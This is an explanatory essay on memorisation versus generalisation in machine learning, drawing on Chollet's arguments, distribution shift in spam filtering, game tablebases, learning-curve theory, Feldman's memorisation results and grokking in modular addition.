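# Memorisation and generalisation when the task distribution is fixed and when it changes

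## The claim and the terms it needs

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples. Engineers give it inputs paired with the right answers, adjust its internal numbers until its answers match, and then use it on inputs that may or may not have appeared in training. It can do well on these inputs by memorisation, which means storing the answers to particular cases and reusing them when the same cases or close neighbours come up. It can also do well because training has left it with a rule, a compact procedure that gives correct answers even for cases that were not stored. Generalisation is correct performance on cases that were not in the training data. A rule can generalise to many new cases, whereas stored answers help only with those close to a stored case.

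How much the difference between memorisation and generalisation matters seems to depend on whether the task stays the same. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google and known for the programming library Keras, argued for a strong version of this view in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. His argument runs roughly as follows.

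1. If the situations in a life came from a "static distribution", one could "brute force" the space of possible behaviours. Memory would be enough.
2. Had our ancestors' environment been static and predictable enough, evolution would have found the best fixed programme of behaviour and written it into the genes. Many insects, on Chollet's account, live on such programmes.
3. Evolution did nothing of the kind with people, who are born with very little knowledge and a great capacity to learn.
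4. So the human world is not static. It changes every day, and the space of possible tasks is infinite besides, so that training on millions of them still covers practically none.
5. Anything that has to cope with change, novelty and uncertainty therefore needs intelligence, by which Chollet means the ability to adapt to things one was not prepared for.

Patel asked Chollet to imagine that someone records the screens of all remote workers, trains a model on the recordings and puts the workers out of their jobs, and asked whether that would still be memorisation. Chollet said yes, because memorisation can automate almost anything as long as the distribution is static. Asked whether most jobs are like that, he granted only that there are potentially "lots of things" one can automate. He therefore allows that many jobs may be static enough, but he didn't say which. Earlier, he had predicted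 that there would be more software engineers in five years' time, because programming means constantly dealing with novelty.

The evolutionary step is the shakiest. The inference from 2 and 3 to 4 is valid, but 2 assumes that evolution can encode whatever stays the same in the genome. A stable world might still hold more detail than a genome can store, and an animal would then do better to learn the layout of its own valley than to inherit it. *On the Measure of Intelligence*, an earlier paper by Chollet (2019), gives the reason in a footnote: evolution is an extremely low-bandwidth channel and can record only what stays stable over long timescales. Whether learning is advantageous only where things change is a question for biology.

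Step 4 also conflates two difficulties, the infinite space of tasks and change over time. An infinite space would present a system with new tasks even if nothing ever changed. Chollet separates the two more clearly in his analogy than in his argument. He compares life to the map in a strategy game, where the player has never explored some areas and knows others only as they were in the past. He says that with complete information about the map, one could memorise every path between any two points. Unexplored areas are gaps in coverage and outdated ones are the result of change, and a memory can have either problem without the other. Uncertainty requires neither, since the next roll of a die is uncertain even though the odds never change.

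### Skill and the hashtable

The 2019 paper has a cleaner version of the first premise. A hashtable stores inputs with their answers so that a computer can go straight to the right entry. An ordinary one returns nothing for an input it does not hold. Chollet proposes one with a "locality-sensitive" hash function, which sends similar inputs to the same place, so that a new input retrieves the answer of its nearest stored neighbour. If the table holds a dense sample of the situations in a video game, each with a suitable action, it can play the game. It can "solve" (his quotation marks) any task for which one can generate unlimited training data. Adding entries does not increase its power to generalise, because the hash function alone determines how far from a stored input its answer applies, and that function stays the same.

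The table can do this only if someone knows the appropriate action for every stored situation, and if situations that the hash function treats as close call for the same action. Enough data must also exist. Chollet cites work on driving in which 30 million training situations were too few for a deep-learning model (a large neural network) to learn the task just by imitating examples.

What the thought experiment establishes is that one can buy skill. Skill, for Chollet, is how well a finished program does on a task; intelligence is the efficiency with which a system turns what it started with and what it has experienced into new skills. Schematically, each task contributes

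$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

to the measure, which then averages over a chosen range of tasks and weights them by their value. Priors are the relevant information in the system before training, and experience is the relevant new information it receives during training. Generalisation difficulty has a definition of its own:

$$GD = \frac{H(\text{Sol} \mid \text{TrainSol})}{H(\text{Sol})}$$

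Here *Sol* is the shortest program that reaches the required skill in the evaluation, and *TrainSol* is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations. *H* is the length of the shortest program that produces its argument, and in the numerator that program is given *TrainSol* as input. The ratio is the share of the solution that remains to be written after fitting the training data. If the program that fits the training data already passes the evaluation, the ratio is zero and the task contributes nothing, however high the skill.

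A fixed task that training has covered scores at or near zero on generalisation difficulty, so success at it does not count towards intelligence. The 2024 argument that a static world needs no intelligence is therefore partly true by definition. Its empirical part concerns what stored answers can and cannot do.

Chollet also grades generalisation. A program that plays noughts and crosses by running through every possible game shows none, because it never faces a situation it has not already covered. Local generalisation handles new cases from a known distribution, given a dense enough sample of it, as when a classifier trained on many pictures of cats and dogs sorts new ones. Broad generalisation handles a whole family of tasks, including situations the designers could not foresee. Chollet's example is a robot that enters a random kitchen and makes a cup of coffee. Extreme generalisation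 handles entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 he found it only in humans and possibly other intelligent species. The hashtable generalises locally, and he judged that the deep-learning systems of the time did too.

Developer-aware generalisation counts only situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered. The developer's experience matters because an engineer can solve an IQ-test puzzle and write the solution into a program, which will then solve new puzzles of that type even though the engineer did the thinking. The formula for intelligence uses this stricter standard by also treating the system's initial state as given when it measures generalisation difficulty.

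### When a task stays the same and when it shifts

"Static distribution" needs an exact meaning, and a spam filter will do to give it one. The input *x* is an incoming message, and the answer *y* is "spam" or "legitimate". The task distribution consists of the probabilities with which messages, and the answers that are correct for them, occur. It splits into two factors:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\, p(y \mid x)$$

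The factor *p(x)* is the probability that message *x* arrives, and *p(y | x)* is the probability that *y* is the correct answer to it. The distribution is stationary if it stays the same over time, so that training and use draw from the same distribution. Its support is the set of messages with a non-zero probability of arriving. A stationary distribution can still constantly produce messages that nobody has seen before.

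Ordinary supervised learning assumes a stationary data distribution, as Jáñez-Martino, Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) note in *A review of spam email detection*, but the distribution of real email changes. Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution a system was trained on and the one it encounters in use. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) classifies cases by whether the distribution of inputs, *p(x)*, the distribution of outputs given inputs, *p(y | x)*, both or neither changes.

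Under covariate shift only *p(x)* changes. In April 2003 spammers began to advertise packs of playing cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted", a campaign that soon faded. Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* uses it to show how fast the content of spam changes. The messages were new, but a recipient would also have called them spam in March. The shift can be milder, as when Christmas offers surge every December and the frequencies change, though the filter may already have stored the messages themselves. It can also be total, as in an example from *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), where a classifier is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and tested only on cartoons.

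Under concept shift, the correct answer to a given input changes. For example, a shop's newsletter is wanted mail while a customer subscribes to it, but the same text is spam after she cancels. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of a news story that is local or world news depending on where the newspaper has its office. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the limiting case, in which the inputs stay the same but every label flips, so the old and new tasks contradict each other on every input.

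Another category in the literature is label shift, or prior probability shift, in which the frequency of each answer changes but the messages within each class stay the same. Fawcett reports that the daily share of spam in one user's mail ranged from 32 to 90 per cent over one month. If a phrase occurs in a tenth of spam and a hundredth of legitimate mail, a message containing it is spam with probability 0.82 at the low end of that range and 0.99 at the high end. So label shift generally changes both factors.

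The kind of shift also depends on what the system takes as its input. According to Fawcett, words like "nigeria" and "assistance" were not strong signs of spam before the "Nigerian money" scam, in which the sender asked for help moving funds out of a Nigerian bank. For a filter that reads whole messages, the scam was a covariate shift, because it brought new texts that were spam from the start. For a filter that checks only for single words, it was a concept shift, because the same words now indicated spam. Writers on spam often call both "concept drift".

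Performance can fall sharply when the task distribution changes. Jáñez-Martino and colleagues trained spam filters on mail collections from 2000 to 2010 and applied them to mail from as late as 2018. Error rates reached 48.81 per cent, whereas published studies of spam filters routinely report accuracies above 90 per cent.

### Three things that go by the name of memorisation

"Memorisation" is the other loosely used word in the argument. A spam filter can use exact recall, storing fingerprints of known spam messages and blocking identical copies, but spammers defeat this by adding nonsense words to each copy. A filter can instead compare a new message with the stored ones and copy the label of the most similar, as Chollet's hashtable does. This recall of near neighbours still works when a few nonsense words are added, but not on a scam unlike any before it. A filter can also store a procedure.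 Some filters strip stray punctuation and bogus formatting codes from a message before they scan it, which turns "v.ia.g.ra" back into "viagra", and the same step works on words that no spammer has yet disguised.

Exact recall requires having seen the same case before, and recall of neighbours requires having seen a similar one. A stored procedure requires neither, and it is a rule in the sense defined at the start.

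Chollet uses "memorisation" for all three, and much of his disagreement with Patel comes from this. Patel brought up GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems on which models then scored about 95 per cent. Chollet called it a memorisation benchmark because a model can pass it by filling new numbers into stored solution templates. Patel objected that nobody says a child who can solve any algebra problem has memorised algebra. Chollet replied that people who learn to add do memorise a program and reapply it, and that most of what people learn in school is like that.

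Yet Chollet's own example, the Caesar cipher, shows the difference between storing particular cases and storing a general procedure, both of which he calls memorisation. The cipher encodes a text by moving each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Chollet said that language models of the day could handle shifts of three or five, which are common on the internet, but failed at nine. If so, they had stored particular cases, because a model that had stored the procedure would have managed nine as well.

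Patel and Chollet disagree less about the behaviour itself than they seem to. Patel pointed out that a network can first store its training examples and later, with more training, learn to answer new ones. Chollet described this as "memorization plus regularization", meaning storage under pressure to be simple. When Patel asked whether that was not generalisation, Chollet agreed that it leads to generalisation.

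Chollet and Patel disagree about more than terminology. Chollet distinguishes retrieving a stored procedure from assembling a new one on the spot when no stored one fits, and in 2024 he held that language models could do hardly any of the latter. Patel thought that larger models were gradually acquiring the ability. His best evidence was Google's Gemini 1.5, which translated a language with fewer than 200 speakers after receiving its dictionary and a grammar book as part of the input. Chollet replied that he "would assume" the model had found a suitable template in its vast training data. This reply is weak because he gave no evidence for it and the same could be said of any success. However, he had said earlier that he would change his mind if he saw a critical mass of cases in which a model adapts to a task that is truly novel relative to its training data.

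The claim raises two questions that can have different answers. The first is whether storage suffices for a fixed task. In Chollet's hashtable example, it does if someone has sampled the task densely enough, but stationarity alone does not provide that sample. A fixed distribution with a vast support will keep producing unseen cases indefinitely. Whether storage suffices then depends on how often those cases occur and how far from a stored case its answer still applies.

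The other question is whether storing answers must fail when the task changes. A covariate shift that only makes some known messages more common leaves every stored answer correct. Concept shift makes stored answers wrong, but it does the same to rules. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) observes that no learned model can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and answers, and that coping with them takes a later phase of learning, possibly from new labelled examples. Adding new entries to a table could count as such a phase. To show that a changing task requires intelligence, Chollet would have to show that a table updated in this way cannot keep up.

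## How stored answers solve a task that does not change

Some fixed tasks are small enough for a table to hold every case. In Connect Four, two players take turns dropping discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game has about 4.53 trillion positions, according to *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026). *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025) describes a table that gives the outcome of best play (win, draw or loss) from these positions. Building the 89.6 GB table took 47 hours on a machine with 128 GB of memory. A program with the table needs no strategy, because it can look up the positions its possible moves lead to and pick a move that preserves the best outcome.

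Chess has similar tables, called tablebases, for positions with few pieces left. The complete seven-piece tablebase covers 423,836,835,667,331 legal positions, according to *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, an announcement by revoof on the chess site Lichess. In one of these positions, the losing side can hold out for 1,034 half-moves (moves by either player) before the other makes a winning capture. The tablebase takes up 18.4 terabytes, or about 0.35 bits per position, which is less than the one bit needed to record a yes or no. Such compression is possible only because the outcomes have many regularities. A practical tablebase is therefore already more compact than a pure list, but the seven-piece one still has no entry for a position with eight pieces.

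A program computes the stored answers for chess from the rules of the game, not from examples. It starts from checkmate and works backwards, so when it reaches a position it already has the value of every position that can follow. Chollet's hashtable, by contrast, needed someone who knew the right action for each stored situation.

Chess has rules as fixed as those of Connect Four, but it has too many positions for anyone to store an answer for each. Ronald de Man, who wrote the generator for the seven-piece tables, gave the counts on a chess forum, posting as syzygy in *7-men Syzygy attempt*. There are about 26 billion positions with five pieces, 3.8 trillion with six and 424 trillion with seven. A game begins with 32 pieces, and Lichess' *Op1* already describes full tables for eight, which would cover about 3.8 × 10^16 positions, as "not on the horizon".

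A partial table can still be useful if the cases it covers come up often, even if they are a small share of all possible cases. The 63 TiB table that Lichess announced covers only eight-piece positions in which a white and a black pawn face each other on the same file. These are 1.3 per cent of all legal eight-piece positions, but about half of those that arise in actual games, because every game starts with eight such pairs and at least one often survives.

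### How often a new case turns up

Most tasks have no complete set of rules for computing answers, so the table of stored answers has to be built from examples. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) analyses the simplest learner that does this. It stores every example with its answer, repeats the answer when the case recurs, and cannot answer a new case. The examples are independent draws from a stationary distribution in which case *i* has probability *p_i*, and each case has a single correct answer.

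Such a learner makes an error on case *i* if *n* examples have all missed the case, which has probability *(1 − p_i)^n*, and the case then comes up, which has probability *p_i*. Adding up over all cases gives the expected error:

$$E_n = \sum_i p_i (1 - p_i)^n$$

This sum is the missing mass, the probability that the next case is new. Hutter points out that his model is formally equivalent to one that Anne Chao used in 1981 to estimate the chance of discovering a new species.

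With 1,000 equally likely cases, the sum reduces to 0.999^n. After 1,000 examples, about 37 per cent of the cases have not come up, because others have come up several times. Each further 1,000 examples reduces the unseen cases to about 37 per cent of their previous number, so after 5,000 examples 0.7 per cent remain. For any finite set of equally likely cases, the error falls exponentially with the number of examples.

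One can estimate the missing mass without knowing any of the probabilities. If one of the *n* examples is picked at random, the chance that its case does not appear among the other *n* − 1 is *E* at *n* − 1. Such a case occurs only once in the whole collection, so the share of examples that occur only once estimates how often the next case will be new. If 1,500 of 10,000 messages occur only once, about 15 per cent of the next messages should be new, provided the distribution stays the same.

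Real cases are rarely equally likely. In many kinds of data a few are very common and a great many are rare, and the frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the probability of the *i*-th most common case is proportional to a power of its rank:

$$p_i \propto i^{-(\alpha+1)}, \qquad \alpha > 0$$

After *n* examples the table holds most of the cases with a probability well above 1/*n* and few of those well below it. The boundary lies at a rank of about *n*^(1/(1+α)). The total probability of all cases beyond rank *k* is roughly proportional to *k*^(−α). Putting the boundary rank in place of *k* gives

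$$E_n \propto n^{-\beta}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}$$

Hutter derives the same exponent with an integral, which also supplies the constant. For α = 1, in his version, the commonest case has probability one half and the error is about 0.886/√n. Here it is next to the 1,000 equally likely cases:

| Examples stored | Error, 1,000 equally likely cases | Error, Zipf with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
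| 100 | 90% | 8.9% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 2.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.9% |

The Zipf table does much better at first, because a few entries cover most of what comes up. It falls behind somewhere past 4,000 examples, and from then on it needs 100 times the data for every tenfold cut in error. The tail can require far more data than that. With α = 0.1 the exponent is 1/11, so a tenfold cut takes a hundred billion times the data, even though the distribution never changes.

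*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) restates Hutter's model with a different exponent, β = 1/(1+α), which agrees with Hutter's only at α = 1. A larger α concentrates probability in the common cases, so a table should learn faster. Hutter's exponent fits this, rising towards 1 as α grows, but Levi's falls towards 0. Hutter's simulated data for α = 0.1 also fit an exponent close to 0.09, while Levi's formula would give 0.91. The different exponent looks like a slip in the restatement. Levi's own results, which concern repeated attempts by a model that has already stored everything, don't depend on this exponent.

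### Learning curves without rules

Hutter wanted to explain why the test error of neural networks falls as a power of the amount of training data, a pattern that researchers at Baidu and OpenAI had found over a very wide range and for many kinds of task. The exponents were mostly below 1/2. By Hutter's account, a model with a fixed, finite number of parameters cannot produce such exponents, because its error typically falls with exponent 1/2 or 1. His table can, since any α below 1 gives an exponent β below 1/2.

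Each case in the table goes from unknown to known in a single step, the first time it comes up. The curve is still smooth because it averages over many cases that arrive at very different times. A smooth power-law curve is therefore no evidence that a system is learning rules, since a learner without rules can produce one.

Hutter also tried the model on real text, taking the first 20,469 words of a book and treating each distinct word as a case to classify. More than half of the distinct words appeared only once. A power law fitted the learning curve reasonably well, but with more data the error fell faster than the fitted law because the vocabulary was finite. He calls the table "totally unrealistic" as a model of deep learning and doesn't know whether his link between the two exponents holds outside it, so the result doesn't establish that networks memorise.

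The same curve can come from a system that learns rules. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, generated sequences of symbols from an artificial grammar. A class label expands into a few symbols, each symbol expands into a few more, and so on down to the sequence the network receives. The expansion rules at one level of the grammar followed Zipf's law, with *a* in the role of Hutter's α. The network had to recover the label from the sequence.

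One set-up had 25 symbols, 25 rules per symbol and two levels, which makes 390,625 possible sequences, so memorising whole sequences would be a poor strategy. According to the theory, the power law begins once the number of examples is well above 625, because the network can detect an expansion rule from the correlation between small groups of symbols and the label. The error then falls with exponent *a*/(1+*a*), the same as for Hutter's table, and the trained networks closely matched this prediction. Cagnetta and colleagues conclude that memorisation alone does not explain the curve. The rare items the network has not yet learned are rules, and each rule applies to many sequences.

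The result changes when the network has to predict the last symbol of a sequence from the earlier ones, which is closer to what a language model does. The network first memorises short combinations, and this stage follows Hutter's exponent. It then reconstructs progressively deeper levels of the grammar, and the grammar's structure sets the overall exponent, whatever the value of *a*. In principle, then, an exponent that differs from the one predicted from the frequencies would be evidence against a plain table. This test requires knowing what counts as a case and how often each case occurs, which is easy for an artificial grammar but hard for ordinary text.

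### How far a stored answer reaches

Exact recall is of little use with photographs or sound recordings, since two of them are hardly ever identical in every detail. The nearest-neighbour rule copies the answer of the stored example closest to the new input. Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, compared it with the best rule that anyone could use. Even that rule makes errors when the same input can go with different answers, and its error rate is the Bayes error, *R\**. For two classes, Cover and Hart showed that as the number of stored examples grows without limit, the error *R* of the nearest-neighbour rule satisfies

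$$R^* \le R \le 2R^*(1 - R^*)$$

If the best possible rule is wrong 5 per cent of the time, copying the nearest neighbour's answer is wrong at most 9.5 per cent of the time, given an infinite sample. If the best rule is never wrong, the error rate from copying falls to zero as the sample grows. Cover (1982), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, wrote that, in a sense, half the classification information in an infinite sample lies in the nearest neighbour.

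As examples accumulate, the nearest one comes arbitrarily close to the new input. If the odds of each answer vary smoothly, they are then practically the same at both points, so the neighbour's answer is like a second draw from the same odds. Suppose messages of a certain kind are spam nine times out of ten. The best rule is to always answer "spam", which is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Copying the neighbour's answer is wrong whenever the two draws differ, which happens 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 per cent of the time.

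The argument assumes stationarity, meaning that stored examples and new inputs are independent draws from one distribution. It also assumes that the odds vary continuously with the input except on a set of probability zero, as lecture notes from Ohio State University state. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, gave two proofs, one of them due to Stone, that do not need Cover and Hart's conditions on the distribution. The result also does not depend on one particular measure of distance. According to *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification* (2014), Cover and Hart worked in general metric spaces, which allow any measure that meets a few basic requirements.

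All of these proofs require an unlimited supply of examples. Lecture notes from Georgia Tech (2020) point out that with limited data the nearest neighbour may be far away, particularly in high dimensions, where it takes many quantities to describe an input.

The number of stored examples needed to cover a task grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. Suppose a stored answer is good for a tenth of the range in each dimension. Covering one dimension then takes 10 examples, covering three takes 1,000, and covering ten takes 10 billion. If a stored answer is instead good for a fraction ε of each range, *d* dimensions contain (1/ε)^*d* cells, each of which needs its own example. Hutter uses the same grid to count the parameters of a model, and notes that if the correct answer can change only at a limited rate, the error shrinks in proportion to ε. With *m* cells, the error therefore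 falls as *m*^(−1/*d*). Halving it in ten dimensions takes 1,024 times as many cells, and even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions.

Hutter cites a proof that no reasonable model, not just a table, can avoid the exponential dependence on dimension when only a function's smoothness is known. A rule can do better than a table only if the task has further structure. Real inputs often have such structure, because pictures of actual things fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel patterns. Hutter mentions later work on networks that replaces the raw number of dimensions with the effective dimension of the data in the network's second-to-last layer. If a system describes its inputs in a way that groups those with the same answer, its stored answers apply to many more inputs. Chollet's hash function does this for his table, but someone has to supply it in advance.

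### Why rare examples can be worth storing

The missing mass measures the loss on cases that have never come up. Cases that have come up exactly once raise a different problem, because a single odd example could be a mistake. In classical theory, a learner should find the main patterns and ignore the exceptions. Neural networks instead typically fit 95 to 100 per cent of their training labels, including wrong ones, even when their accuracy on new data is only 50 to 80 per cent. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that fitting the training labels this closely can be right when the data has a long tail.

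He models each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for instance, include many species from many angles, and some combinations are rare. In the simplest version, each subpopulation is a single case whose label one cannot predict well from the others. The learner doesn't know in advance how frequent any particular case is. Feldman then proves a lower bound on the error of any learning algorithm:

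$$\text{error} \ge \text{best achievable error} + \tau_1 \times (\text{once-seen examples it gets wrong})$$

The last term is an average over training sets. The factor τ₁ is the expected frequency of a case, given that it occurred exactly once in training. Each such case that the learner fails to fit adds τ₁ to its error.

Feldman works this out for 50,000 cases with frequencies proportional to 1/*i* and 50,000 training examples. About 17 per cent of the examples occur only once, and τ₁ is about 0.47/*n*, roughly five times the frequency of the rarest case. By the earlier argument, about 17 per cent of new draws will also be cases absent from the training set. With ten equally common classes, a guess at these is wrong nine times in ten, so even the best learner has an error of about 15 per cent. A learner that does not fit once-seen examples has an error about 7 points higher, at 22 per cent.

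A learner cannot tell from a single example whether storing it will be useful. Suppose that a photograph of an oddly lit owl appears once in a training set of *n* images. It may belong to a kind of picture with a frequency of around 1/*n*, in which case more are likely to turn up, or it may be an outlier that will never recur. In Feldman's model, storing an outlier does no harm, but ignoring an atypical picture that does recur lowers accuracy on others like it, so the best policy is to store both.

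The argument also applies to some wrong labels. A learner should store the label of an example it has seen only once if that label is more likely than any other to be correct, even though some of the labels it stores this way will be wrong. But if the training data contain many other examples of the same subpopulation, the learner can infer the correct label from them, and storing the wrong one can do harm.

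The result depends on two conditions. Cases with a frequency near 1/*n* must together make up a substantial share of the distribution. With 1,000 equally likely cases and 50,000 examples, each case appears about 50 times on average, so almost no case is seen only once. The label of a once-seen example must also be hard to infer from the rest of the data. A learner that has found a rule covering the owl can fit that example without memorising it.

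Feldman's measure of memorisation takes account of this second condition. For a training algorithm *A*, a training set *S* and its example *i*, with input *x_i* and label *y_i*, the score is

$$\text{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr[h(x_i) = y_i \mid \text{trained on } S] - \Pr[h(x_i) = y_i \mid \text{trained on } S \text{ without } i]$$

where *h* is the trained model and the probability covers the randomness of training. An ordinary picture of a cat scores near zero, because a model that has never seen it still gets it right. A picture that the model gets right only after training on it scores near 1. The score thus leaves open what is physically in the network and measures only how far success depends on having met that example.

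### Testing the theory on images

Feldman's own evidence was indirect. Differentially private training formally limits how much any single example can affect a model, which prevents the model from storing individual labels. Feldman cites results by Papernot and colleagues, in which such models reached 98 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 99.2 per cent without the restriction, and 82.7 per cent on photographs of house numbers, compared with 92.8 per cent. The lower accuracy fits the theory, but private training restricts everything a model can learn from an example, so it could lower accuracy for other reasons.

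Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, then measured memorisation directly. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 4,000 each on CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits). Each network trained on a random 70 per cent of the training images, so they could score any image by comparing the networks trained on it with those that were not. The same runs served for every image, whereas removing one image at a time and retraining would have taken millions of runs. They also compared the two groups on test images to estimate how much each training image influenced each test image.

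On ImageNet, about 32 per cent of the training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, whereas removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. The difference is modest, but on the classical view removing the memorised images should do less harm than removing random ones, because the memorised images include mislabelled and unrecognisable ones.

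The theory also predicts that particular stored examples should help with particular new ones. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of a memorised training image and a test image of the same class, where training on the first raised the chance of classifying the second correctly by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet, covering 1,462 test images (2.92 per cent of the test set). For 1,298 of these test images, only one training image had an influence that large. There were 1,015 pairs in CIFAR-100 and only 35 in MNIST, as one would expect, because MNIST's digits vary little and each class has many examples.

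They then retrained the network on CIFAR-100 without the training images from these pairs. Overall accuracy fell from 76.06 to 73.52 per cent, and accuracy on the test images from the pairs fell from 72.14 to 45.38 per cent. The drop on those test images accounts for nearly all of the overall drop, so the removed training images had helped with almost nothing except the test images that resembled them.

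This resembles nearest-neighbour recall, except that the network learns its own measure of similarity instead of comparing raw pixels. Feldman and Zhang trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its internal description of each image, and retrained only the final layer on random subsets. Just 38 images then had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. Most of the memorisation had already happened in the layers before the final one, which had learned to place odd images close to others of their class.

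It is debatable how much of this counts as generalisation. When the influence exceeded 0.4, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same series of photographs. This was an artefact of how people had assembled the collections, and a particular problem in CIFAR-100. Recognising a second copy of a stored photograph is barely generalisation. But more than 80 per cent of the influences were below 0.4, and those pairs mostly showed similar-looking objects in separate photographs, so a stored exception did help with a new case. It could help because the test images came from the same collection as the training images and included the same rare kinds of picture.

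## Why networks sometimes learn a rule where a table would do

A network trained on a fixed set of examples can meet its training target by storing every answer, without learning a rule. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how readily networks do this. They took CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one, so one cat might be labelled a ship and another a frog. No rule connects these labels to the pictures. A network with 1.65 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) still got every training label right. On new pictures it scored 9.78 per cent, about the same as guessing. With the true labels and the same settings, it again fitted the whole training set but also got 85.75 per cent of new pictures right.

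On ImageNet, another network learned 95.20 per cent of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories. Learning random labels took only a small constant factor longer than learning true ones. Networks could also fit labels when pure noise replaced the photographs.

The 50,000 random labels contain about 166,000 bits (log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, per label). That is a tenth of a bit per parameter, so the network had ample capacity to store them. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple two-layer network can reproduce any labelling of *n* examples in *d* dimensions with only 2*n* + *d* parameters. For CIFAR-10, that is 103,072 parameters, a sixteenth of the number in their network.

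These results rule out limited capacity as the reason networks learn a rule instead of merely storing the true labels. In classical theory, a learner that can fit only simple patterns does well on new cases, because a simple pattern is unlikely to fit many examples by chance. But a network that can fit random labels is not restricted to simple patterns. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) presents the puzzle that the network generalises well even though the set of functions it can learn is not simple.

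A network can also learn a rule and memorise individual cases at the same time. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and the error on new images rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks had learned the remaining regularity and memorised the rest case by case. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that even networks trained on fully random labels learn properties of the images as well as memorising the labels, and that this can speed up or hinder later training on new images.

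### Addition on a clock face

Modular addition is easier to study than a task like recognising cats, where nobody can write down the rule and it is therefore hard to tell when a network has found one. It works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2 because the count starts again at 12. With 113 positions instead of 12, there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add, and a table listing the answer to each would solve the task completely.

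Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small Transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) on 30 per cent of this table, or about 3,830 sums. The network soon answered all of these correctly but failed on the roughly 8,940 it had not seen. Training continued on the same 3,830 sums, and much later accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

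Reusing the stored answer from a similar example can work for photographs, but it cannot explain the network's late success on addition. If the network has stored 40 + 50 = 90, that answer is wrong for 40 + 51 and for every other sum that differs in only one of the two numbers.

Nanda and colleagues took the trained network apart to find out what it was computing. It had placed the numbers around a circle, as on a clock face, so that each number *a* became an angle *wa*, represented by its sine and cosine. The network then combined the two inputs in the way the school formula does:

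$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

For each possible answer *c*, the network computed a score proportional to cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns. With a single circle, the closest wrong answers have a cosine of 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1. The network therefore used several circles, each with the numbers spaced differently, and added the scores. The correct answer scores highest on every circle, while a wrong answer that comes close on one usually scores much lower on another.

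This is a rule because it gives the answer to any of the 12,769 sums, whether or not the network has stored that answer. The network also learned the rule more gradually than the jump in accuracy suggested. The part of the network that computes the rule grew gradually while accuracy on unseen sums was still poor, and that accuracy rose sharply as the network lost its stored answers.

### What makes the rule cheaper

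The stored answers were already perfect on the training data, so something other than accuracy must have favoured the rule. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to the size of the weights. A network gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and the training loss keeps falling as the gap between the correct answer's logit and the others grows, even when every answer is already right. Training of this kind also includes weight decay, a penalty that grows with the size of the weights. Together, the loss and the penalty favour whichever circuit produces larger logits from the same total weight. In this account, the rule is the more efficient circuit but is slower to learn, so the stored answers come first.

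Storing answers becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, because each new sum adds an entry to the table, whereas the circuit for the rule already covers it. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted a critical dataset size above which the rule is more efficient than the table.

Counting bits gives a rough idea of how this works, though Varma and colleagues measure cost in weight, not bits. Each answer modulo 113 carries log₂ 113, or about 6.8, bits. A table of *n* sums therefore needs about 6.8*n* bits, and a rule that takes *R* bits to encode is cheaper once

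$$n > \frac{R}{6.8}$$

If the rule took 5,000 bits, it would take less space than a table of 734 or more sums. The 3,830 training sums take about 26,000 bits to store and the full table takes 87,000, but the rule would take 5,000 bits in either case.

The strongest evidence for this account is ungrokking, an effect that Varma and colleagues predicted and then found. They took a network that had already learned the rule and trained it further on a dataset smaller than the critical size. Its accuracy on unseen sums fell from perfect to low. The rule still gave correct answers, but storing so few sums was more efficient than using the rule. Near the critical size, they found semi-grokking, in which delayed generalisation stops at partial accuracy.

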